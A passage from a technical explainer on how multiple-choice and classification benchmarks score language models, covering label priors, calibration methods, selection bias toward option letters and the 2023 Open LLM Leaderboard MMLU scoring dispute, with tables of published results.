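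In both examples the winning paraphrase is also much shorter, and Janeiro and colleagues asked for a telegraphic version of each option. They argue that length isn't the main cause, since ParaEval picks the shortest option no more often than standard scoring does. But with scores divided by the number of characters, the English–Spanish gap on ARC-Easy shrank only from 4.3 points to 2.5, so ParaEval is probably correcting partly for length.

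Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the right option, which raised the 1B English model's accuracy on MMLU from 33.3% to 62.5%. The right option then gets six chances to score well and each wrong option gets one, so even a model that scored options at random would improve. The figure therefore doesn't measure hidden knowledge. Janeiro and colleagues treat such results as an upper bound, and for this reason they paraphrase every option in the actual method.

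Larger open models behave much like the small ones. In English, the best paraphrases changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B from 65.8% to 66.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 65.4% to 62.6% on HellaSwag. Nemotron-3 120B went from 66.5% to 67.1% on ARC-Challenge and from 68.0% to 64.7% on HellaSwag. Their English–Spanish gaps shrank by roughly a point or two on most tests but mostly remained. These models weren't trained on matched English and Spanish data, so the rest of the gap may be a real difference in their ability in the two languages.

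ParaEval roughly triples the amount of text to process. With the standard evaluation software, the average run for an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds instead of 23 on eight GPUs. The paraphrases also need checking, because a change in meaning can turn a wrong option into a right one. Two annotators from the team checked 20 paraphrases in each language, a small sample for a method that rewrites every option in a benchmark, and rejected one, in English. With a fixed set of labels, such as four news topics, the evaluator can write the synonyms once and check each by hand.

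## Labels a model favours before it reads the input

A label prior is the probability a model gives a label when the prompt has no input, or only filler. If an evaluator deletes the news story from a prompt and leaves "Topic:", the model will still give some labels more probability than others. A label with a high prior can score highest on texts it doesn't fit.

The previous section used the prior to correct for competition between wordings, but a model can favour a label even when no other wording competes with it. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, had five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes named "circle" and "square". Each prompt included four solved examples per class, so the models had seen which two words to use. All five answered "circle" for nearly every sentence. Accuracy alone can hide this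 failure, because a model that always gives the same label scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, the same as random guessing.

### Frequent labels, recent labels and common words

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found label priors while studying why GPT-3's accuracy depended so much on the prompt. They drew ten sets of four labeled film reviews and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced the instability to three biases.

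Majority label bias is a preference for the label that occurs most often among the solved examples. With a single example in the prompt, the model often repeated that example's label. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, its accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one. In a test of factual knowledge with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time.

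Recency bias is a preference for labels that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example had more influence than the three before it.

Common token bias is a model's preference for words that appear often in its training text. DBpedia has the same number of texts in each class, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a class name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

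Newer models still have label preferences, but these three biases don't always predict them. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With three "Yes" examples and one "No", it accepted 86.0% of the answers, while human annotators accepted 56.5%. With one "Yes" and three "No", it accepted 58.0%, almost the same as with balanced examples. A second dataset gave the same pattern. They suggest that the judge favours "Yes" and that "No" examples first have to cancel this preference. But with balanced examples the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the annotators', so the preference isn't visible in their data. They also tested only one set of examples for each skewed ratio, and the "Yes"-heavy set had a different mix of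 question types.

In Guo and Yuan's experiments, the model favoured the more frequent of two label words in only 7 of the 14 cases where the frequencies differed clearly. The model's prior, measured with only "Answer:" in the prompt, matched the favoured label in 28 of 37 cases. Evaluators should therefore measure the prior, since word counts don't reliably predict it.

### Contextual calibration

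Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias and divides it out. It needs no labeled data beyond the examples already in the prompt:

1. Write the usual prompt, solved examples included, but put filler such as "N/A" where the text to classify would go.
2. Compute each label's share within the label set. For one prompt with two film reviews as examples, "Positive" got 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%.
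3. Put a real text in place of the filler and compute the shares again.
4. Divide each label's share by the share it got with the filler, and choose the label with the highest result.

With $C$ for the examples and $x_0$ for the filler, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid C, x_0)}$$

This is the prior-corrected score from the previous section, without the logarithm and with the prior taken from the filler prompt. Shares and raw probabilities give the same ranking. "Calibration" here refers to zeroing an instrument such as a scale, and doesn't mean that the resulting numbers match how often the predictions are right.

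With two labels, the method amounts to moving the cut-off. In the film-review prompt, "Positive" is now chosen only if its share is above 61.8%, instead of 50%. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the model's scores separated good reviews from bad ones well, but the usual cut-off was in the wrong place.

In the two-text example, suppose that the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.04 after filler and "Business and Finance" 0.0027:

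| Text | Candidate label | Probability | Label prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, interest rates | Sports | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 1, interest rates | Business and Finance | 0.0135 | 0.0027 | 5 |
| 2, football match | Sports | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| 2, football match | Business and Finance | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 1 |

Both predictions are now right. Compared with filler, the interest-rate story makes "Sports" half as probable and "Business and Finance" five times as probable. These priors are invented to show the mechanism. Both predictions stay right only while the prior of "Sports" is between about 1.5 and 37 times that of "Business and Finance". At 40 times, the football story would be classified as business.

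On real tasks, the correction produced large gains where the uncorrected model did badly. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, which has four news topics. With four examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 79.9% on film reviews. With eight examples, the largest model got 95.6% on film reviews without the correction and 95.3% with it. The correction also made accuracy depend less on which examples were in the prompt. On AG News with four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across example sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

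### Choosing the filler

Contextual calibration assumes that an input without content should give every label the same score. This raises the question of which inputs have no content. Zhao and colleagues tried several, with these accuracies in percent:

| Filler | Film reviews, one example | AG News, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| the | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| N/A | 74.2 | 64.5 |
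| abc | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| A string of random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| the man. | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every filler helped, but the choice changed the result by up to ten points. The average of three fillers became their standard method.

"N/A" can itself favour a label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts are identical, which pushes the model towards saying that they match. Dividing by the label probabilities measured with "N/A" then lowers the matching label's score on every real pair. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that on sentiment tasks, correcting GPT-J with "N/A" left it biased towards the positive class.

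Fei and colleagues also found a bias that neutral filler doesn't reveal. One of their datasets consists of tweets, about half of them hateful. Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral", but given random words from the tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. The dataset's vocabulary alone was enough to trigger the label. Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore builds the filler from the task's own texts. They draw as many random words as an average text has, compute the label probabilities, repeat this 20 times and average the results.

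With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets where this bias is strong was 47.4 uncorrected, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. Correcting with a poor estimate of the prior can be worse than not correcting. With no examples, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration, which uses in-domain words, raised it to 65.9.

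Batch calibration drops the filler entirely and uses the average over a batch of real test texts as the reference point. Guo and Yuan compared it with contextual calibration on prompts where a model gave nearly every text the same label. They counted a prompt as repaired if the predictions returned to rough balance:

| Number of labels | Prompts with the failure | Repaired by contextual calibration | Repaired by batch calibration |
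|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 894 | 49 | 824 |

Batch calibration has an advantage in this comparison because the two-label test sets had equal numbers of texts from each class. Subtracting the average nearly guarantees balanced predictions, whether or not they are correct. Accuracy still recovered in 36 of the 45 two-label cases, far more than with contextual calibration.

The failure is probably rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments, where many of the label words, such as "circle", had nothing to do with the task. Something in the set-up may also have made the models unusually prone to it. Llama 3 8B did no better than chance at classifying film reviews even with the labels "positive" and "negative", whereas GPT-3 had reached 95.6% on that task five years earlier.

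If every prompt contains the same examples, the evaluator needs to measure the prior only once. Some systems choose new examples for each text, which changes the prior. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that estimating the prior again for every text can take too much compute to be practical, while ignoring the change can lower accuracy.

### Classes that are not equally common

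Labels should get equal scores for an empty input only if the classes are equally common. If 2% of incoming messages are spam, the model should give "not spam" a probability of 98% before it reads a message. Contextual calibration would instead give the two labels equal scores.

An evaluator who knows how common the classes are can add this information back. As the previous section showed, the ratio is proportional to the probability of the text given the label. Multiplying it by the class's real frequency $f_y$ therefore gives a score for how probable the class is:

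$$\frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid C, x_0)} \cdot f_y$$

Suppose that 95% of the stories in the two-text example's news feed are about sport. The interest-rate story then scores 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for "Sports" and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 for "Business and Finance". The evidence favours business by a factor of 10, but sport is 19 times as common, so the prediction is "Sports" again. This is wrong for that story, but if the ratios are accurate, the rule makes the fewest errors over the whole feed.

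Batch calibration has a similar problem. A batch can have a high average score for "Sports" because most of its stories are about sport. Subtracting that average can push the less obvious sports stories into another class.

If the class frequencies are unknown, the evaluator needs some labeled data, either to count the classes or to set the cut-offs directly. Fine-tuning on a few labeled examples can adapt the model to the task's label distribution. *Beyond Performance* (2024) compares this approach with contextual and domain-context calibration.

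The choice also depends on the measure. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, however rare, so it suits treating the classes as equally common. On a lopsided test set, favouring the common class can improve accuracy.

### Priors for labels of several tokens

Zhao and colleagues' version corrected only a label's first token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to whole labels with normalized contextual calibration, which corrects for both length and the prior. The method takes the geometric mean of a label's token probabilities after the real text, which is the exponential of their mean log-probability. It then calculates the same quantity after each of five fillers (an empty string, a space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum") and divides the first result by the average of the five. Their formula doesn't show that the prior is also normalized for length, but their worked example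 only makes sense if it is.

With a single filler, the logarithm of the result for a label of $m$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big[\log P(y \mid C, x) - \log P(y \mid C, x_0)\Big]$$

This is the prior-corrected score divided by the number of tokens. In the two-text example, the long label's ratios of 5 and 1 become their cube roots, 1.71 and 1. The ratios for "Sports" stay at 0.5 and 2.5, so both predictions are still right.

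The experiments used the eight datasets from the earlier sections, which have between 4 and 150 classes, and five models. These are the average macro-F1 scores with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Summed score | Mean per token | Contextual calibration | Normalized contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 60.3 |
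| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 15.6 | 58.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 38.7 | 39.6 | 12.9 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 24.1 | 64.5 |

The normalized method is ahead on average for every model. Without examples its lead over the summed score is larger, at 46.7 against 30.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The results by dataset show where the gains and losses come from. All are for Llama 3.1 8B with five examples, and the last two columns keep the length normalization but take the prior from random in-domain words or from a batch average:

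| Dataset | Summed score | Contextual calibration | Normalized, neutral filler | Normalized, in-domain words | Normalized, batch average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83.8 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| SST-5 | 42.3 | 23.9 | 38.2 | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Yahoo | 61.3 | 8.1 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| DBpedia | 83.4 | 1.0 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 41.0 | 5.3 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| TREC-50 | 28.2 | 0.2 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
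| Banking77 | 37.8 | 0.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| CLINC150 | 55.9 | 1.0 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Average | 54.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 65.9 |

Plain contextual calibration failed almost completely on the datasets with many long labels. It scored 1.0 on DBpedia, the same as a classifier that gives every text the same one of the 14 labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that long labels have tiny prior probabilities, so dividing by the prior gives them the highest scores. To illustrate this, they add the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth label in a sentiment task. For a delighted product review, the summed score gives the passage almost no probability, but contextual calibration gives it 99%. The normalized method gives it 4% and gives the correct label, "very positive", 81%.

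The ratio goes wrong for long labels when small differences build up over many tokens. A tiny prior alone doesn't cause this, because a long label also has a tiny probability after the real text. Suppose that any real text makes each token of any label 1.5 times as probable as filler does, because the prompt now looks normal. A one-token label then gains a factor of 1.5 and a ten-token label a factor of 58, whatever the text is about. Taking the tenth root of the long label's ratio brings its factor back to 1.5.

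The collapse doesn't always happen. In the noisy-channel experiments, a prior correction without length normalization more than doubled GPT-2 Large's accuracy on DBpedia. The label names, the filler and the examples probably all affect whether the differences build up.

The normalized method lost to the summed score on AG News and SST-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to the prompts, in which five examples are enough to show the model all four or five labels, so that a correction only adds error. The last two columns of the table suggest that the neutral fillers caused the losses by giving a poor estimate of the prior on these two datasets, and that the correction itself did no harm. When the prior is estimated from in-domain words or a batch average, the loss on AG News disappears and the normalized method beats the summed score on SST-5, by 7 points with the batch average.

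The method also helped on multiple-choice questions in the answer-text format, though less. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.8 to 37.9 on OpenBookQA and from 55.7 to 58.4 on CommonsenseQA. The candidates change with every question, so the examples can't make the model prefer a frequent or recent label. Only the biases from length and common words remain.

In contrast, Guo and Yuan report that the normalized method repaired none of 15 cases where a model always gave the same label. They may have tested length normalization without the prior. Some of their label pairs, such as "positive" and "negative", have the same number of tokens, and for one-token labels the normalized method is the same as contextual calibration, which did repair that pair.

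### Famous names among the options

When the options are names of people or places, models tend to give more famous names a higher label prior. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured fame by Wikipedia page views. Across 22 open models, the correlation between a name's page views and the probability the model gave that name when shown no question averaged 0.70.

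They took 12,210 questions from four datasets, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and used the page views to select three of these for each version of a question. The right answer stayed the same. In one version the wrong options were random, in another they were all more famous than the right answer, and in a third they were all less famous. The open models saw the list of options and the researchers scored the letters. The two commercial models wrote out a letter. These are accuracies in percent on 874 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts:

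| Model | Random wrong options | More famous wrong options | Less famous wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Abdallah and colleagues' main evidence is a correlation between answering correctly and the fame of the chosen option. Averaged over the open models, it went from −0.23 with random wrong options to −0.86 with famous ones. But when the wrong options are all more famous than the right one, every error means choosing a more famous name, so even a model whose choices didn't depend on fame would show a strongly negative correlation. The open models' accuracy barely changed between the two versions, and Gemma's rose. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name can be easier to rule out than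 an obscure but plausible one.

Other figures from the same experiments are better evidence that models favour famous options. When the wrong options were famous, Llama 3 8B answered 54.5% of the questions wrongly and chose one of the two most famous wrong options on 51.7%. That is about 95% of its errors, compared with 67% if it had picked at random among the three wrong options. The two commercial models lost 6 to 7 points when the wrong options became more famous. The preference was much weaker in a version where "None of the above" was right. There, the models chose the one famous name 34% of the time and each of the two obscure names about 27% of the time. Models seem to favour famous options, but the effect on accuracy varies a great deal with the model and the question.

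To check whether the pattern depends on scoring letters, Abdallah and colleagues also scored the full answer sequence by its log-likelihood for four models. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.6 points lower, and the correlations differed by at most 0.03. The similar correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the design produces much of the correlation under any scoring rule. Accuracy again didn't fall when the wrong options were famous. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 42.3% with random options and 43.8% with famous ones.

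Contextual calibration of the letters can't remove a preference for famous names, because it corrects each letter by the same factor on every question, whatever name is next to it. Abdallah and colleagues lower each option's probability according to its page views, by an amount they fit on a small labeled sample. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 67.0% when the wrong options were famous. But the right answer in that version was always the least famous option, so a program could score 100% without reading the question. When the right answer was the most famous option, the correction raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on average across eight models.

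## Scoring option letters instead of answer texts

The letter format makes most of the corrections in the last three sections unnecessary, because the evaluator scores only the letters, so an option's length and wording no longer affect its score. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) gives the example of a question that asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. Shakespeare's English is improbable text in most contexts, but that doesn't lower the correct option's score when the model only has to produce "C". The letter format also takes one run per question, while scoring answer texts takes one run per option, or two with the prior correction.

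Listing the options also lets the model compare them before it answers, which the answer-text format doesn't allow. But the model now has to both work out which option is right and produce the letter that stands for it. A model that can identify what Earth's core consists of still fails the question if it can't connect "iron" with "B".

### Symbol binding

Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect options with their symbols, and they show an example where the largest GPT-3 fails at it. With the options "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans" in that order, the model gave "A" the highest probability. When they reversed the order, "A" still had the highest probability, though it now stood for French beans.

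To measure this ability, Robinson and colleagues gave models 100 OpenBookQA questions, each with its four options in all 24 possible orders. For each question, they computed the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 100%, so a high score doesn't require knowing the answer. The paper gives 25% as the chance level, but that is the score of a model that always picks the same letter, since each option has that letter in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that picks at random scores about 35%, because by luck it picks some options more often than others.

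GPT-2 and a small InstructGPT were close to 25%, and the largest GPT-3 did somewhat better. Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made from GPT-3 by further training on code and on following instructions, were far ahead. The same models gained from the letter format. The table shows accuracy in percent with five solved examples, first for the best of three answer-text scoring rules and then for letters:

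| Model | OpenBookQA (science) | StoryCloze (story endings) | RACE-m (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 / 41.4 | 76.4 / 70.8 | 57.2 / 50.2 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 / 77.4 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 66.8 / 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 / 83.0 | 84.0 / 97.4 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 and InstructGPT differ by one point when the answer texts are scored and by 36 points when the option letters are scored. InstructGPT's extra training probably taught it how to use a list of options, but not much science. The letter format tests that skill as well as science knowledge.

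Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches models symbol binding, because programs constantly link names to values. Training on code can't be enough by itself, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code did no better than GPT-2.

Researchers can test binding almost in isolation by putting the answer in the question. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colors. Because such an item requires no knowledge of corn, a model that fails it has a problem with the format.

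Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested whether Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B choose an option and find its letter in separate steps. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict the model's answer on school science questions. A probe could already predict it at the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer". Then they shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place. At that early point, the probe still identified the position of the chosen option, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in the model's late layers, the probe identified the new letter but not the position. The models seem to pick an option first and look up its letter afterwards. Editing the activations directly also supported this order. The study covers only two fairly small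 models and easy questions, but it explains how a model can choose the right option and still output the wrong letter.

### Favorite letters

Selection bias is a preference for an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured it by moving the right answer of every MMLU question to the same position. These are some of the accuracies in percent, without solved examples:

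| Model | Original order | Right answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B scores 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo when the answers are in their original order, but 3 points above it, at 68.2%, when every right answer is A. That 68.2% is not evidence of knowledge, because a program that always prints "A" would score 100% on the same version.

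Zheng and colleagues compute a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C and so on, and measure its selection bias as the standard deviation of those accuracies. A model with no preference for any letter would score near zero. All 20 models in the study had some selection bias, but they favored different letters, even within a family of models trained on the same data. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced the bias and sometimes moved it to another letter.

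An option's letter normally matches its position, because B is always second. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias on MMLU barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1. Then they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option, and the bias fell to 1.0. They conclude that models mainly favor certain letters and less often certain positions. The preference for letters is a label prior like those in the previous section. But removing the letters also changes what the model has to output, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the letters alone. Without the letters, some models still preferred certain positions, and Llama 2 13B's bias grew from 7.5 to 9.6.

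Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, separated the two more cleanly on a classification task. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got 100% of the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones. To test whether the model was biased toward positive answers, they swapped the words, and it then favored "(B) Negative". To test whether it was biased toward the last option, they listed (B) first, and it still favored (B), which pointed to a bias toward the letter itself. When they used "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" instead, the model got 75% of the positive and 96% of the negative snippets right. Half of the snippets are positive, so overall accuracy rose from about 57% to about 85%.

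Removing the letters altogether means using the hybrid format. When Zheng and colleagues tested this without solved examples, average accuracy fell by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. With five examples, it rose by 1.2 and 4.0 points, and 14 of the 20 models did better on MMLU without letters. Zheng and colleagues advise against removing the letters because it usually made models less accurate, but this advice seems wrong for the usual few-shot test.

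Further training doesn't reliably remove the preference either. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found it in models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions and attributed it mainly to weak symbol binding. They reduced it by including the option texts in the training loss, so the model also learned what each letter stood for.

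### Averaging over option orders

An evaluator can cancel selection bias by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. The evaluator averages the probability of each option's letter across the orders and predicts the option with the highest average. Using every order takes 24 runs per question for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. The usual shortcut is to rotate the list, which puts every option next to every letter exactly once and takes only as many runs as there are options.

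PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, needs hardly any extra runs. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two factors, one for the letter itself and one for the option next to it:

$$P(d \mid \text{order}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; q(d)\; b(o)$$

Here $q(d)$ is the model's prior for the letter $d$, $b(o)$ is its belief in the option $o$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of the letters add up to one. Now take the logarithm and average over the $n$ rotations of the list. Every option stands next to every letter once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average. What differs between the letters is only the prior:

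$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \log P(d \mid \text{order}) = \log q(d) + \text{constant}$$

An evaluator can estimate a model's prior for each option letter without knowing the right answers, by taking the geometric mean of the letter's probability over different orders of the options. In an invented example, a model gives A 0.70 and B 0.30 when "iron" is A and "quartz" is B. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, so without a correction it chooses "iron" the first time and "quartz" the second. The geometric means are 0.648 for A and 0.346 for B, which rescale to a prior of about 0.65 and 0.35. Dividing each probability by its letter's prior and rescaling gives "iron" 0.555 in both orders.

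PriDe estimates the prior this way on a small part of the test, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the results. For all other questions it runs the model once and divides by that average. The division is the same as in contextual calibration, but the prior comes from real questions instead of filler. With four options the total cost is 1.15 times that of the plain test. These are the average changes over the 20 models, in points and without solved examples:

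| Method | Runs per question | ARC-Challenge: bias | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: bias | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letters, texts scored | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 | −6.2 | −7.0 |
| PriDe, prior from 5% of questions | about 1.2 | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| Averaging over rotations | 4 or 5 | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 |

PriDe reduces bias about two thirds as much as averaging does, but improves accuracy less than a quarter as much. One likely reason is that averaging also combines the model's predictions from several prompts, which tends to be more accurate than using a single prediction, even when the model favors no letter. Accuracy from averaged runs therefore doesn't measure how well the model answers a question when prompted once.

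PriDe's assumption that one prior fits all questions can also fail, because a model's preference may vary from question to question. Llama 2 70B had little selection bias on MMLU, and PriDe increased it from 4.1 to 5.7.

### Patterns in the solved examples

Solved examples give a model another way to choose a letter without using the question. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested this in *ABCD* with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions, each made of 5 to 20 random English words. The four options are also random words, and one is randomly marked as correct, so understanding the questions can't raise accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

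They gave it to 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, together with five solved examples, and moved the right answers in the examples and test questions to the same position. If the answer to every example was C, so was the answer to the test question. The models wrote out their reasoning and then a letter, so this wasn't label-likelihood scoring, but the same shortcut is available there. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 95.4% and Nemotron-Cascade 8B 95.2%. GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its reasoning. Qwen3 8B didn't mention them but still averaged 66.7%, and the lowest average was 40.3%.

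The paper's text and results table give different scores for one control. According to the text, all models scored around 25% when the answers stayed in their original random positions, but the table lists scores of up to 99.4% for the original order. Random positions can't produce a score that high, so the table probably shows results for one of the versions with moved answers instead.

Nowak and colleagues instead propose putting an identical dash in front of every option, asking the model to repeat the full text of its choice, and using a sentence-similarity model to match that text to the nearest option. With this protocol, most models scored close to 25% on NonsenseQA, although GPT-OSS still averaged 54%. Having the model write the answer text instead of a letter mattered more than replacing the letters with dashes.

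The shortcut also appears on real benchmarks, not just on nonsense. GPT-OSS got 74.3% on CommonsenseQA in the original order and up to 88.5% when all the right answers, including those of the examples, were in the same position. With the new protocol, it stayed between 70.8% and 74.0%. Across five benchmarks and all models, the variance between versions fell to about a third of what it was. It didn't fall on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor of MMLU with ten options per question, and the protocol isn't designed to correct preferences for positions. Some models also lost accuracy in the original order. Phi-4, for example, dropped from 83.1% to 78.0% on CommonsenseQA.

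For label-likelihood scoring, balancing the letters among the solved examples, as Gu and colleagues do, is a cheaper precaution.

### Three scores for one exam

The choice between letters and texts first caused a public dispute in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, then at the top, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU and found that each scored something different.

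The original program, from the benchmark's own creators, compared the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's HELM checked whether the model's most probable next token was the right letter. The lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. All three gave the model five solved examples. The accuracies in percent, where guessing gets 25%, were:

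| Model | Letters (original) | Next token (HELM) | Letter and text (harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B led when the program scored letters, and Falcon 40B led when it scored whole answers. GPT-NeoX and Falcon 7B do about as well as guessing when the program scores only letters, but clearly better when it also scores the answer texts. The prompts also differed slightly, such as in a line naming the subject. Those differences probably mattered less than the scoring method, since the original program and HELM also used slightly different prompts and their results are within 2.4 points of each other.

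Contributors to the harness then rewrote its version of MMLU to match the original, and Hugging Face recalculated the leaderboard. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after scoring more than 11,000 models. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers were still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare.

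### Reporting the better of two formats

Gu and colleagues propose the OLMES standard in response to such mismatches. They collected published scores for ARC-Challenge. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which scored answer texts, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B nearly tied at 59.4% and 60.2%. In Meta's documentation, which used option letters, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both evaluations used 25 solved examples, and their results were published under the same name.

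Gu and colleagues then scored 15 base models both ways. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest scored near chance with letters and clearly better with answer texts. The strongest models did worse with answer texts than with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, got 69.0% with texts and 93.7% with letters. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its MMLU accuracy with letters stayed at chance until the model had seen about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its accuracy with texts, which leveled off.

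OLMES therefore requires evaluators to score every model in both formats and report the higher result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of the OLMo models, follows this rule for its multiple-choice tests.

The rule is sensible for showing what each model can do, since it doesn't lower a small model's score for lacking a skill unrelated to science. It is less good for comparing a model scored by answer texts with one scored by letters. OLMo 7B scores 46.4% on ARC-Challenge by answer texts, and an updated version of the same size scores 66.9% by letters. These two scores aren't enough to tell how much of the 20-point gain comes from being better at science and how much from symbol binding. Reporting both scores for both models would help.

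Gu and colleagues chose among the formats by accuracy. A team at the University of Oslo objects to this method and proposes judging the test setups themselves.

### Which setup gives a usable signal

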